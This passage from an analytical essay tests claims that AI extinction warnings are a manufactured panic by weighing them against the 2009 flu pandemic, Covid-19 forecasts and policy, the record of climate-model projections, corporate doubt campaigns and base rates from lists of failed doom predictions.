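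The true Canadian toll was probably less than twice the confirmed one, and a similar correction would leave British deaths far below the planning figure of 65,000. Before 2009, the WHO had also suggested that a future pandemic might kill 2 million to 7.4 million people. The highest estimate in the table is less than a third of the low end of that range.

But the estimates show that the pandemic was real. The virus killed mostly people under 65, whereas seasonal influenza kills mostly older people. In the Netherlands it caused less than a third as many deaths as an average flu season but almost as many lost years of life, about 15,800 compared with 17,900. It killed an estimated 77 Dutch children under five, compared with 16 in an average season.

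## Covid-19

On 26 February 2020 the Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben called the Covid-19 epidemic an invention. Italy had recorded about 400 cases and 12 deaths, and three days earlier the government had sealed off eleven northern towns. The WHO later estimated that the pandemic caused almost 15 million extra deaths worldwide in its first two years. Agamben was wrong about the disease, but critics who compare AI warnings with Covid-19 mostly object to how governments responded, which can be bad even when the danger is real.

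### Agamben's argument

A state of exception is a period in which a government suspends ordinary law to deal with a threat. Agamben had argued for years that this was becoming a normal way to govern. In *The state of exception provoked by an unmotivated emergency*, Agamben (2020) applied the theory to Covid-19. He began with a statement from Italy's National Research Council that the country had no epidemic and that 80 to 90 per cent of infected people had mild or moderate symptoms. He concluded that the disease was not much different from a normal flu.

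Agamben therefore gave another explanation for the government's decree, which banned travel in and out of affected towns, closed schools and museums, and stopped public gatherings. He suggested that terrorism was exhausted as a justification for emergency powers and that an epidemic was the ideal replacement. He also thought the public had developed a need for collective panic. In his account, governments frighten people, who then give up their freedom to the same governments in return for safety.

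Securitisation theory leaves open whether a threat is real, but Agamben's argument works only if the threat was minor, because otherwise the decree has an obvious explanation. The statement he quoted also included an estimate that 4 per cent of patients needed intensive care. Italy had about 5,200 intensive-care beds, so at that rate 130,000 people falling ill at about the same time would have filled them all. Critical Legal Thinking's *Must Society be Defended from Agamben?* (2020) describes his premise as the claim that Covid-19 troubles most patients no more than flu does. That was true, but a disease that is mild for most people can still kill a great many if nearly everyone catches it.

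Agamben correctly predicted that the restrictions would spread to every region. The Italian government locked down the whole country on 9 March. By the end of the month, Italy had recorded more than 12,000 deaths from Covid-19, and the province of Bergamo had nearly seven times as many deaths from all causes as in a usual March.

Agamben's argument changed during those weeks. On 11 March, in *Three Notes on the Virus (in sequence)*, Agamben (2020) still referred to a "so-called" epidemic. He suspected that leaders were getting what they had often wanted, closed universities and online lessons, but allowed that they might share the fear they were spreading. On 17 March he wrote that the problem was the epidemic's effect on ethics and politics, not the gravity of the disease. He said Italians were giving up work, friendships and even funerals for "bare life", his term for mere biological survival.

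The Polis Project's *Coronavirus, naked life and the importance of Giorgio Agamben* cites these clarifications as proof that Agamben did not dismiss the reality of the virus. That is a fair reading of the 17 March note, but not of the February article. His later question about what a society is worth if it values only survival is a serious one, however deadly the virus was.

He also expected governments to keep their new powers after the emergency. From October 2021, Italian workers had to show proof of vaccination, recovery or a negative test, a stricter rule than most people would have guessed in February 2020. But the state of emergency ended in March 2022, and the universities went back to teaching in person.

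His theory does not easily explain how other governments behaved. Leaders who wanted a pretext for emergency powers could be expected to seize on the pandemic, but Trump told the journalist Bob Woodward in March 2020 that he liked to play the virus down, and British ministers hesitated for weeks.

### How dangerous the disease was

People who speak of a "Covid panic" may mean that the disease was mild, that the forecasts were wrong or that the restrictions were unjustified. Only the death toll can show whether the disease was mild.

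In May 2022 the WHO estimated that 14.9 million more people died in 2020 and 2021 than would have died without the pandemic, with a range of 13.3 million to 16.6 million. Countries had reported only 5.4 million Covid-19 deaths. The WHO's statisticians projected the expected number of deaths from earlier years and subtracted it from the number that occurred. About half of countries lacked complete monthly records, so the statisticians estimated their deaths with a model that used data including income, the share of positive Covid-19 tests, and rates of heart disease and diabetes.

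India's government rejected the WHO's estimate of 4.7 million excess deaths in India, almost a third of the world total. The WHO cut its German figure by more than a third after critics found a fault in the projection. Yet the reported deaths alone, which don't depend on a model, were more than nine times the highest estimate for the first year of the 2009 influenza pandemic.

Excess deaths include people who died because hospitals postponed their treatment, so a critic could blame some of the total on lockdowns. But in 2020 New Zealand had one of the strictest lockdowns and kept the virus almost entirely out, and fewer people died there than expected. Restrictions alone evidently didn't kill people on anything like the scale of the global total.

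The danger varied enormously with age, however. Andrew Levin and colleagues estimated in 2020 that the virus killed about 0.01 per cent of infected people aged 25 and about 15 per cent of those aged 85. A healthy student was right to think the disease posed little danger to him, though he could still pass it to older relatives.

### Whether the forecasts were sound

The best-known forecast came from Neil Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial College London on 16 March 2020. They assumed that each infected person would infect 2.4 others at first and that 0.9 per cent of infected people would die. They projected that, without any control measures or spontaneous changes in behaviour, the virus would infect 81 per cent of the population and kill about 510,000 people in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States. They called that scenario unlikely.

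Governments acted and people stayed at home, so the actual deaths can't show what would have happened otherwise, as with other self-defeating warnings. Critics often compare these figures with the actual deaths and call the forecast a wild exaggeration, which is a mistake for this reason. Some forecasts did describe the policy that a country went on to follow, and it is fair to check those against the outcome.

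| Forecast | Policy assumed | Predicted deaths | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imperial College, 16 March | None, and no change in behaviour | 510,000 in Great Britain | No fair comparison |
| Imperial College, 16 March | Isolating the sick, quarantining their households, and distancing by over-70s | About 250,000 in Great Britain | No fair comparison, because the government soon went further |
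| Ferguson to a parliamentary committee, 25 March | Lockdown | Unlikely to exceed 20,000 in the UK | More than 40,000 by the end of June |
| Researchers in Sweden who adapted the Imperial approach, April | Sweden's existing, mostly voluntary measures | About 96,000 in Sweden | Fewer than 6,000 by the end of August |

Ferguson's forecast of deaths under lockdown was too low, which counts against the idea that he always exaggerated. The Swedish forecast was far too high, and it is the best evidence that such models could badly overestimate deaths. One likely reason is that they allowed too little for people protecting themselves. Using mobile-phone data, the economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson found that visits to American businesses fell by 60 per cent in the spring of 2020, and that legal orders accounted for only 7 percentage points of the fall. So it is also a mistake to credit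 lockdown with preventing all the deaths that make up the difference between the forecast of 510,000 and the actual toll.

Other criticisms of the Imperial paper are valid too. Ferguson had written much of the code over a decade earlier for influenza, with little documentation, and outsiders couldn't inspect it when the government was making its decision. His team released a tidied version weeks later, and Stephen Eglen, a Cambridge scientist, reproduced the main results. Peter Coveney and colleagues found in 2021 that the program had 940 adjustable parameters and that uncertainty about a few of them greatly changed the predicted deaths. The original paper gave readers little sense of this. It also openly left out the economic and social harms of each policy, so it could not show on its own that lockdown was worthwhile.

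The assumption about the virus's fatality rate proved fairly accurate. Researchers in Spain tested more than 60,000 people for antibodies and concluded that between 0.8 and 1.1 per cent of infected people had died.

### Whether the measures were justified

*In Covid's Wake* (2025), by the Princeton political scientists Stephen Macedo and Frances Lee, argues that governments adopted severe restrictions on weak evidence and that experts treated disagreement as a threat. In 2019 the WHO reviewed measures against pandemic influenza and rated the evidence for most of them as poor. It advised against quarantining people who had been exposed to the virus but weren't ill. A few months later, many governments confined entire populations. The review is weaker evidence about a coronavirus, because influenza has a shorter incubation period, but governments hadn't acquired much better evidence in the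 meantime.

Macedo and Lee also found that, before vaccines were available, American states with longer closures did no better at limiting Covid-19 deaths than states that reopened early. This is suggestive, but the virus reached some crowded north-eastern states before anyone had taken precautions, and those states then kept strict rules. A comparison that doesn't fully allow for this will make the rules look less useful than they were.

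People who say the danger was manufactured have stronger evidence about how officials treated dissent. In October 2020 three epidemiologists published the Great Barrington Declaration, which proposed that people at low risk should live normally while governments protected the vulnerable. Four days later Francis Collins, director of the NIH, called the three "fringe" in an email to his colleague Anthony Fauci and asked for "a quick and devastating published take down". There were good objections to the declaration. It was vague about how to protect old people who lived with their families or depended on carers, and vaccines arrived two months later, so delaying infections saved lives. Collins could have made those objections without trying to discredit the epidemiologists.

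The UK Covid-19 Inquiry made a very different criticism in November 2025. Its chair, the former judge Heather Hallett, described the response of Britain's governments as "too little, too late" and called February 2020 a lost month. She found that ministers might have avoided lockdown if they had brought in milder restrictions sooner. She thought lockdown was unavoidable once they had failed to do that, but that starting it on 16 March instead of 23 March would have prevented about 23,000 Covid deaths in England by July, or 48 per cent of the total.

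A week mattered that much because infections were doubling every three or four days. But the figure of 23,000 comes from a model, again from Imperial College. It has the same weakness as the other forecasts, since people had already begun to stay at home before the order.

Hallett disagrees with Macedo and Lee about lockdown, but much of what they say is compatible. Quick, mild action in February 2020 could have saved lives even if closing schools for much of the following year did more harm than good. Hallett acknowledged that lockdown left lasting scars and brought ordinary childhood to a halt. Neither work supports the claim that the epidemic was invented.

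### The comparison with AI

Lind objects to hasty and sweeping laws, though his headline, which calls AI extinction "the new Covid panic", sounds like a claim that the danger is small. He quotes a post by Lina Khan in support, but it supports him less than he suggests, because she wrote that governments can pursue new efforts while also enforcing the old laws.

Koonin and Atlas (2026) made a broader attack on official expertise in the *Wall Street Journal* on 5 October 2026. *Covid, Climate and the 'Consensus Trap'* describes a pattern in which institutions present the output of unvalidated models as fact, the press repeats it, and dissent is treated as misconduct. Steven Koonin is a physicist and former energy official. Scott Atlas advised Trump on Covid-19 in 2020 and is defending advice he gave then. Their only point about the size of the danger is correct: deaths were concentrated among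 the elderly, and this was known by the spring of 2020. The rest of their case on Covid-19 concerns school closures, vaccine mandates, missed medical care and the treatment of critics, including Atlas.

They don't mention AI, but Sydney Williams wrote in a 14 October essay carried by the newsletter actforcanada that they could have included the recent reaction to it. He suspects that people who warn about AI fear lawsuits, want to discourage competition or enjoy the attention. But he accepts that a malicious person could use AI to do great harm and that regulation may be needed.

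The pattern Koonin and Atlas describe applies to reassurance as well as alarm, as one of their own examples shows. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the consensus was that the banks were safe. The economist Raghuram Rajan dissented in 2005, warning that the system could fail, and Lawrence Summers called his premise "slightly Luddite". If officials ever agreed that AI was safe and mocked anyone who doubted it, that would also be a consensus trap.

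There is no consensus of either kind on AI, because company heads and the president contradict each other in public. Nobody has confined the population or closed the schools over AI so far. For now, therefore, the complaint about emergency policy made without challenge can only be a caution about what governments might do.

Bate gives the clearest version of that caution in *How a Techno-Optimist Became a Grave Skeptic*, an essay for the Brownstone Institute, which campaigned against lockdowns. He says the pandemic changed his mind about institutions rather than technology. When officials believe survival is at stake, they are rewarded for looking decisive and punished for admitting errors, so he doubts they could be trusted to restrain AI. This argument works even if AI is very dangerous. But an institution that handles uncertainty badly may do too little as easily as too much, and Hallett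 found that British officials had erred by waiting.

People who warn about AI also cite the pandemic. In February 2026 the software entrepreneur Matt Shumer compared the moment to the weeks before Covid-19 upended society, when hardly anyone was talking about the virus, and said AI would be much bigger. Joe Buccino, a retired US Army colonel, replied in RealClearWorld that everyone is talking about AI, and that the warnings never explain how the harm would happen. His complaint about vagueness was reasonable then and still applies to many predictions of extinction, though not to Amodei's September warning about swarms of AI agents.

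Claims about Covid-19 could be checked against data sooner than some warnings about AI can be. In February 2020 nobody knew how deadly the virus was, but hospitals were counting deaths within weeks and researchers had antibody surveys within months. Agamben's comparison of the virus to a normal flu was plainly wrong by April, and so was the Swedish forecast by the summer. Cyberattacks by AI agents can also be counted, but a forecast of human extinction could remain unrefuted for decades whether or not it is sound.

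Governments that wait for deaths to be counted respond late, because people who die of Covid-19 typically do so about three weeks after infection. By the time the British death toll looked alarming, the virus had already infected most of those who would die in the next three weeks. A government that acted early could expect to learn soon whether it had overreacted, and could then lift the rules. With AI, governments may never find out, so legislators who adopt emergency powers against it would need to decide in advance when those powers expire and what evidence would justify renewing them.

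## Climate change

Scientists have been forecasting global warming with computer models since about 1970, and most of the early forecasts matched later temperature measurements well. Critics who say climate danger was manufactured can point to real exaggerations, but these mostly concerned when a particular disaster would arrive or how likely one extreme scenario was, not whether the planet would warm.

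The Dossier lists ice-free Arctics, drowned coastal cities and hundreds of millions of climate refugees as predictions whose dates have passed. But it doesn't name anyone who made them, so a reader can't tell whether the mistakes came from scientists, campaigners or headline writers.

Some people have gained from climate alarm. In December 1997, a lobbyist for the energy company Enron wrote in an internal memo that the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to limit greenhouse gases, would do more for Enron's business than almost any other regulation. Enron sold natural gas, which emits less carbon dioxide than coal, and hoped to trade emission permits. The memo is strong evidence of what Enron wanted, but the evidence on whether the world is warming comes from temperature records.

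### Testing the forecasts

*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 old projections of global average temperature with measurements taken between each projection's publication and 2017. Ten were consistent with the measurements, meaning that the difference between the projected and measured trends was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Four predicted too much warming and three too little.

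A projection can fail for two quite different reasons. The model may get the physics wrong, or the modeller may guess wrongly how much carbon dioxide and other pollution people will emit. To separate these, Hausfather and colleagues used radiative forcing, which is the extra energy, in watts per square metre, that such changes add to the climate. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds about 3.7 watts. They therefore calculated, for each model and for the real world:

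implied warming from doubled carbon dioxide = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in forcing)

"Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections" tested 17 projections by comparing the warming each implied for a doubling of carbon dioxide with the warming implied by measurements. The calculation uses forcing, which is the change in Earth's energy balance caused by factors such as greenhouse gases. It divides the rise in temperature by the rise in forcing, then multiplies by about 3.7 watts per square metre, the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide. If the temperature rises by 0.5°C while forcing rises by 1 watt per square metre, the implied warming is 1.85°C. A model with sound physics should give about the same figure as the measurements even if it assumed the wrong emissions. Fourteen of the 17 projections were consistent with the measurements.

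The most famous failure on the simpler test came from James Hansen, a NASA scientist who told the US Senate in 1988 that global warming had begun. The scenario he thought most plausible overestimated later warming by about 54 per cent. Forcing in that scenario grew 27 per cent faster than it did in reality, mainly because he expected more methane and more CFCs and related gases, which governments then restricted to protect the ozone layer. This explains much of the error. His model also seems to have been somewhat too sensitive, though the remaining difference is within the margin of uncertainty.

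Even without the correction for emissions, ten of the 17 projections were accurate, and the others included both overestimates and underestimates, which doesn't look like a campaign to exaggerate. A critic might object that the correction is too lenient, and the uncorrected score is the relevant one for someone who wanted to know in 1988 how hot 2017 would be.

The results have other limits. Some models from the 1970s were right partly by luck. They ignored the time oceans take to warm, which made their projections too hot, but they also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made the projections too cool. Projections with only a few years of data have wide margins of error, so they pass the test easily. The test covers only average temperature, so a good score isn't evidence that predictions about crops or refugees are reliable.

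One of the researchers, Gavin Schmidt, works at the NASA institute where Hansen built his model, but the team published its data and code. The thermometer readings don't depend on NASA either. One of the five temperature records in the test comes from Berkeley Earth, a project started by the physicist Richard Muller, who had doubted the earlier records. A foundation run by the oil billionaire Charles Koch helped fund it. In 2011 Muller's team reported about as much warming as other groups had.

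Oil-company scientists had reached similar conclusions long before. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) collected all 16 known warming projections that scientists at Exxon, later ExxonMobil, reported between 1977 and 2003, in seven internal memos and five published papers. Ten of the 16, or 63 per cent, were consistent with later temperatures. Counting each graph or table once, instead of each emissions scenario, gives ten out of 12, or 83 per cent. The projections averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, compared with 0.19°C for academic and government models. Exxon's scientists also expected human-caused warming to be detectable by about 2000. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, reported in 1995 that it already was.

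This counts against the claim that scientists invented global warming to win grants, since Exxon paid these scientists and would have profited if they had found nothing to worry about. However, Exxon's scientists usually built their models with academics, and they took four of the 16 projections from other people's research.

### What the critics get right

Some well-known predictions were badly wrong, and they came from different kinds of source.

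| Claim | Who made it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Arctic summers could be free of ice by 2013 | Wieslaw Maslowski, an oceanographer, in 2007, and then news headlines | About 5 million square kilometres of ice remained in September 2013 |
| A 75 per cent chance of an ice-free Arctic at some point in summer within five to seven years | Al Gore, a campaigner and former US vice president, in 2009 | About 4 million square kilometres remained in September 2016 |
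| Himalayan glaciers would very likely disappear by 2035 | The IPCC, in a 2007 assessment | The IPCC withdrew the claim in 2010 |
| 50 million environmental refugees by 2010 | A map on the website of the UN Environment Programme | The agency took the map down in 2011 |

Gore attributed his figure to Maslowski, who said he didn't know where the percentage came from. The IPCC had been much more cautious in 2007, reporting that late-summer ice almost disappeared towards the end of the century in some projections. Gore's missed date therefore casts doubt on other dates he gives, but is a poor reason to distrust the IPCC. The glacier claim is a better example for critics because it appeared in an official assessment. The IPCC had taken it from a report by the campaign group WWF that relied on a magazine interview, and the IPCC's reviewers failed to remove it.

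The most consequential overstatement was probably about a scenario called RCP8.5, in which human activity adds 8.5 watts per square metre of forcing by 2100. The Week's *The worst-case climate scenario just got better* (2026) quotes a climate scientist who describes carbon dioxide almost tripling and the world becoming about 4.5°C hotter than before industrialisation. Reaching that level would take roughly five times as much coal as people burn now. Climate modellers had a good reason to study the scenario, because strong warming is easier to distinguish from natural variation.

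Many people presented the high-emissions scenario RCP8.5 as what would happen if nothing changed. Hausfather (2019), in *The high-emissions 'RCP8.5' global warming scenario*, noted that a sizeable share of recent studies of climate impacts used it, and that people frequently called it "business as usual". In January 2020 he and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* that this label was misleading. They expected existing policies to lead to about 3°C of warming. Researchers as well as journalists made this mistake.

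Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended the scenario in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions* (2020). They pointed out that total emissions so far were within 1 per cent of it, and argued that it was also the best match up to the middle of the century. However, newer scenarios with much lower emissions later in the century fit the near-term figures better. Close agreement up to 2020 is also weak evidence of how much coal people will burn in 2080.

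Mann (2020), in *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, objected to Hausfather and Peters partly because a newspaper article dismissing the need for rapid emissions cuts had used an earlier version of their argument. The worry is understandable for someone who wants those cuts, but an argument's usefulness to opponents doesn't make it wrong. Critics can fairly complain if scientists hold back corrections for that reason.

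In 2026 an international team that designs climate scenarios dropped the high-emissions scenario RCP8.5. Its new highest scenario reaches about 3.5°C of warming by 2100, which its lead author, Detlef van Vuuren, said would still have considerable impacts. In a post on 16 May, Trump claimed that experts had admitted their projections "were WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" Yandell (2026) replies in *Trump Misrepresents Climate Change Scenarios* that the revision was scheduled and partly reflects the world's progress in moving away from fossil fuels. On that account, RCP8.5 is partly a self-defeating warning, because people built wind farms and solar panels that the scenario didn't include.

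That can't be the whole explanation. In 2017, Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi had already called the scenario extremely unlikely because its assumptions about coal were unrealistic, according to Antenna 3's *Oamenii de știință spun acum că scenariul apocaliptic RCP 8.5*. If they were right, much of the danger in RCP8.5 would never have arrived, whatever governments did. Dessler nevertheless maintains in *The Worst Case Is Still on the Table* that the worst remains possible. Warming depends on how strongly the climate responds as well as on emissions, so ruling out the highest emissions doesn't completely rule out the highest temperatures.

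In *The IPCC's Cancelled RCP 8.5 Scenario*, Blackmon goes further than Trump and calls RCP8.5 a political tool for "galvaniz[ing] action through fear". Campaigners did use it that way, but climate researchers criticised the scenario in their own journals for years and then dropped it, which they probably wouldn't have done if its main purpose was to frighten people. They also dropped some very low scenarios because governments weren't cutting emissions fast enough to reach them.

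### Assessments that said too little

In 2013 Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and two colleagues argued that climate assessments had tended to understate the danger, which they called "erring on the side of least drama". Scientists value restraint and fear embarrassment if a dramatic claim proves false, so a committee that has to agree on every line will tend to choose the milder version. Some of their evidence came from sea level, which had been rising by about 3.3 millimetres a year, while the IPCC's central projection was less than 2.

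Forecasts of Arctic ice loss were overstated and understated at the same time. Julienne Stroeve and colleagues found in 2007 that September ice had shrunk by 7.8 per cent per decade since 1953, while climate models had on average simulated a loss of 2.5 per cent. The models behind the IPCC's assessments had therefore underestimated the loss, and someone who read only the assessments would have expected the ice to last too long. Maslowski's date, from the same year, was far too early and would have misled anyone who heard only from campaigners.

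Brysse and colleagues chose examples that suited their argument rather than scoring every IPCC prediction. For global temperature, Hausfather and colleagues found no systematic error in either direction. The case that predictions were understated is therefore convincing for ice and sea level but not for climate science as a whole. It still counts against the idea that official bodies always exaggerate, since the IPCC had the same funding and supposed motives when it underestimated sea level rise.

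### Manufactured doubt

Some companies deliberately made the danger of climate change look less certain than their own scientists thought it was, following a model from the tobacco industry. In January 1954, a few weeks after their executives met in New York, cigarette companies published a "Frank Statement" in more than 400 newspapers. It questioned the link between smoking and cancer and promised to pay for research. An executive at the cigarette company Brown & Williamson wrote "Doubt is our product" in a 1969 memo explaining the method.

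*Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, traces the method from tobacco to acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. They found some of the same people in several of these disputes. Frederick Seitz, a physicist and former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, helped the tobacco company R. J. Reynolds distribute money for medical research from 1979 and later disputed global warming. Opponents of regulation can delay it by continuing to ask for more evidence, without proving that a product is safe, because governments seldom regulate while they think scientists disagree.

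Oreskes and Conway think Seitz and his allies, who were Cold War scientists, were driven less by money than by fear that environmental regulation would lead to socialism. They may well have believed what they said, so people who help to manufacture doubt can be sincere.

The evidence about Exxon is more direct. A 1988 internal memo recommended that the company "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science. Its chief executive, Lee Raymond, said in 1999 that climate projections rested on "completely unproven" models or sheer speculation, and his successor, Rex Tillerson, called the models "not competent" in 2013. Yet Supran and colleagues found that the company's scientists had reported about as much uncertainty as academics did, and that none had suggested there might be no human-caused warming.

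Exxon replies that its understanding developed along with everyone else's. Its spokesman told Fortune (2023) that its climate research had produced more than 150 papers, including 50 peer-reviewed ones. This is a good answer to the charge that Exxon hid its research, but it doesn't explain why its executives contradicted it. In 2019, Exxon won a case in which New York State accused it of misleading investors about the future costs of climate regulation. The judge didn't rule on whether it had misled the public about the science. Supran and Oreskes aren't neutral either, because they have given expert help to people suing oil companies, but the memos and the executives' words are public.

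Climate sceptics had a chance to find similar evidence against scientists in November 2009, when hackers released more than 1,000 emails from the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia. In one, the unit's director described using a "trick" to "hide the decline" in a graph of past temperatures. The decline was in temperatures inferred from tree rings, which had stopped matching thermometer readings after about 1960. The scientists should have told readers about this mismatch. An inquiry commissioned by the university found that the graph was misleading and that the scientists had not been open enough, but it didn't doubt their honesty. The emails contain nothing like the Exxon memo's instruction, and nobody in them admits to believing that the warming isn't real.

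### Climate change at the Security Council

On 17 April 2007 Britain brought climate change to the UN Security Council for the first time. Papua New Guinea's ambassador, speaking for Pacific island states, said that small islands faced dangers as serious as those from guns and bombs. In securitisation theory's terms, he named something that must survive and a threat to its existence. Pakistan, speaking for a large group of developing countries, objected that other UN bodies should handle the subject, and the Council took no action.

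After another debate in 2011, the Council said only that climate change might "in the long run" aggravate existing threats to peace. In December 2021 Ireland and Niger proposed a resolution to make climate a regular part of the Council's work on conflict. Twelve of the fifteen members voted for it, but Russia vetoed it.

Governments also did little at home that was outside normal politics. The Paris Agreement of 2015 lets each country choose its own target. The British House of Commons declared a climate emergency in May 2019 but gave ministers no emergency powers. President Biden was an exception in 2022, when he used the Defense Production Act to support the manufacture of solar panels and heat pumps. In January 2025, President Trump instead declared a national energy emergency to speed up the production of fuels including oil and gas.

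Whether all this amounts to a failed securitisation depends on what the word means, and *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) notes that even specialists find "climate securitization" difficult to define. In 2012 Olaf Corry, a scholar of international relations, offered a different description. He distinguished a threat, which directly causes harm and which people try to defeat, from a risk, a condition that makes harm possible and which people try to manage. An army at the border is a threat, and a government may suspend ordinary rules to repel it. Living on a flood plain is a risk, and the usual response is a long programme of precautions such as higher walls and stricter building codes. Corry called presenting something as a risk "riskification", and argued that it fits climate politics better than securitisation does.

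His distinction weakens the claim that climate alarm was a pretext for emergency powers, because governments hardly used any. Unlike an emergency, a programme to manage a risk has no obvious stopping point, because some risk always remains. People who dislike climate policy therefore have more reason to worry about permanent rules than about rule by decree. The same concern applies to the evaluators and licensed testing that Amodei wants for AI, which are closer to risk management than to emergency measures.

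### How far the comparison with AI goes

Climate forecasts start from testable physics. John Tyndall showed in a laboratory in 1859 that carbon dioxide absorbs heat, and in 1896 Svante Arrhenius estimated how much the world would warm if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled. Claims about extinction from AI have no such foundation. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) takes the danger seriously but concedes that thinking about future AI catastrophes "involves a great deal of speculation". It also says that the AI systems of 2020 were too limited to threaten humanity's survival. AI has become far more capable since then, but nobody has found an equation that converts its capabilities into a probability of extinction.

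Climate change now has a measured trend too, but forecasters didn't always have one. In the early 1970s, scientists thought the world had been cooling for decades, yet most models from that period correctly projected the later warming because their physics was good enough. The main weakness of the AI extinction forecasts is therefore the lack of a tested relationship between something people can measure, such as how well an AI system breaks into computers, and the predicted disaster. It matters less that AI hasn't yet killed large numbers of people.

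The companies' behaviour also differs. Fossil-fuel companies played down the danger of their products, while several AI companies play theirs up. Kayser-Bril observes that even the nuclear industry, which has experienced catastrophes, always minimised the risk. Technology companies do still play down some harms, and they have an obvious reason to do so when alleged victims take them to court. Kayser-Bril reports that in a trial in March 2026, experts for Meta and YouTube argued that the evidence was too weak to blame the companies' products for addiction.

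Exxon's internal forecasts are persuasive because they were bad news for Exxon. A public warning from an AI company is weaker evidence, since the company may benefit from it. Even so, critics who say these companies manufactured the danger have not produced anything comparable to the Exxon documents. They would need to show that a company's own researchers privately think the danger is much smaller than its executives claim. The Anthropic researchers who spoke out in September 2026, Coxon and Hubinger, did not sound less alarmed than Amodei.

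## What lists of failed warnings can show

Some critics of AI warnings argue that people have predicted technological doom for a century, that it has never come, and that the latest prediction is therefore probably wrong too. Unlike arguments from a single precedent such as Y2K or the missile gap, this one relies on a base rate, the share of similar past cases in which something happened. A base rate is a sensible starting point for judging an unfamiliar claim, but these critics have mostly taken theirs from lists of warnings known to have failed.

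### A century of predicted doom

The political scientist John Mueller begins his list with the British politician Stanley Baldwin, who said between the world wars that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. In 1979 the scholar Hans Morgenthau wrote that the world was moving towards a nuclear war that nothing could prevent, but the Cold War ended peacefully. Mueller says that alarmists then worried about Japan, China and terrorism, and were finally left with AI.

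In an essay for CSIS, James Lewis calls AI the latest in "a series of panics, all of which have proven to be wrong". He recalls that the *New Republic* announced an age of famine in 1964, and that writers in the early 1970s thought the Earth couldn't sustain 4 billion people. The population is now more than 8 billion. He also mocks a pundit who said in 2019 that the next pandemic would quickly kill tens of millions, since by his count Covid-19 killed 7 million in three years. But 7 million is only the official count. The WHO estimates almost 15 million extra deaths, which puts the pundit much closer to the truth than Lewis allows.

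Ben Landau-Taylor's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, 2026) gives the fullest history, from the aftermath of the First World War through radioactive fallout, overpopulation, exhausted resources and nuclear winter to AI. Landau-Taylor finds the same sequence each time. Researchers describe something that would destroy civilisation if it went far enough. Some of them then argue, on weaker grounds, that it could happen within a decade or two, and activists and journalists drop the caveats. After twenty or thirty years most people lose interest. He doesn't claim that this pattern refutes the AI warnings, and says that each prediction needs judging on its technical merits. His history is mainly a reason to look closely at the evidence that a possible catastrophe could happen soon.

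Some of the warnings on these lists failed only in part. Mueller presents Baldwin's remark as a fear of chemical weapons, which armies hardly used in the Second World War, but the longer passage that Palladium quotes shows that Baldwin was talking about aircraft. Civilisation survived the war he predicted, but bombers destroyed much of Dresden, Tokyo and Hiroshima. Palladium also lists industrial pollution, then explains that most wealthy countries forced companies to clean it up in the 1970s, so the warnings may have helped to prevent the harm. Mueller himself agrees with a *New York Times* editorial that society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to, which people seldom do without a warning.

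### The Population Bomb

The best example of a failed forecast is *The Population Bomb* (1968), by the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich. He wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now".

Severe famines struck in the 1970s, including one in Bangladesh in 1974 that may have killed more than a million people. But worldwide famine deaths were in the millions, not the hundreds of millions, and the world's death rate fell. Farmers in India and Pakistan had begun planting new high-yield wheat, and India's wheat harvest roughly doubled between the mid-1960s and the early 1970s.

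Ehrlich gave a decade and a number, so anyone could check the forecast. He also said that no emergency programme could work, which ruled out the defence that people had prevented the famines by acting on his warning. In 2009 he and his wife Anne argued that the book's imagined futures were scenarios, not predictions, but he had stated as fact that famines would happen in the 1970s.

A false alarm can do serious harm, as fear of overpopulation did in India. In 1976 and 1977 the government there sterilised about 8 million people, many of them under pressure, to slow population growth.

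Ehrlich's mistake was to extend one trend, population growth, while assuming that farmers could do little in response. An AI forecast would have the same flaw if it extended the growth of hacking ability and assumed that nobody would improve their defences. His failure is much weaker evidence against a forecast that rests on different reasoning.

### From a list to a probability

Suppose a critic lists ten predictions of catastrophe, all roughly comparable to the AI warnings, and all ten failed. The chance that the next one comes true isn't zero, because ten is a small sample. A standard formula for this situation, Laplace's rule of succession, gives:

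estimated chance = (past successes + 1) ÷ (past cases + 2)

With no successes in ten cases, the answer is 1 ÷ 12, or about 8 per cent. That is close to Evan Hubinger's estimate that AI has a more than 10 per cent chance of killing everyone within a decade. Twenty failures lower the answer to 4.5 per cent, and about a hundred lower it to 1 per cent.

The formula favours predictions of doom because it assumes that, before anyone looked at the record, every success rate from 0 to 100 per cent was equally likely. Someone who starts out thinking the end of the world is very unlikely will get a much lower figure. But that figure depends mostly on the starting belief, so the critic needs to defend that belief directly.

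The choice of cases also matters. Mueller's list includes the rise of Japan, which is not a technology. A list of dangers that scientists saw in their own work would be quite different. It would include recombinant DNA and the atomic bomb, and scientists overestimated the danger of only the first.

### Warnings that people ignored

In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers. Britain banned the last form of asbestos in 1999. The WHO estimates that exposure at work still causes more than 200,000 deaths a year worldwide.

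Leaded petrol has a similar history. Five workers died in October 1924 after handling the lead additive at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey. The following year Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, warned that lead poisoning would develop so slowly that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public noticed. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021, long after researchers had shown that lead damages children's brains.

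Neither warning appears in the lists by Mueller, Lewis or Landau-Taylor. Landau-Taylor could fairly reply that he was writing about apocalypses, and that asbestos never threatened civilisation. But these cases count against the broader claim that alarms about technology usually turn out to be false.

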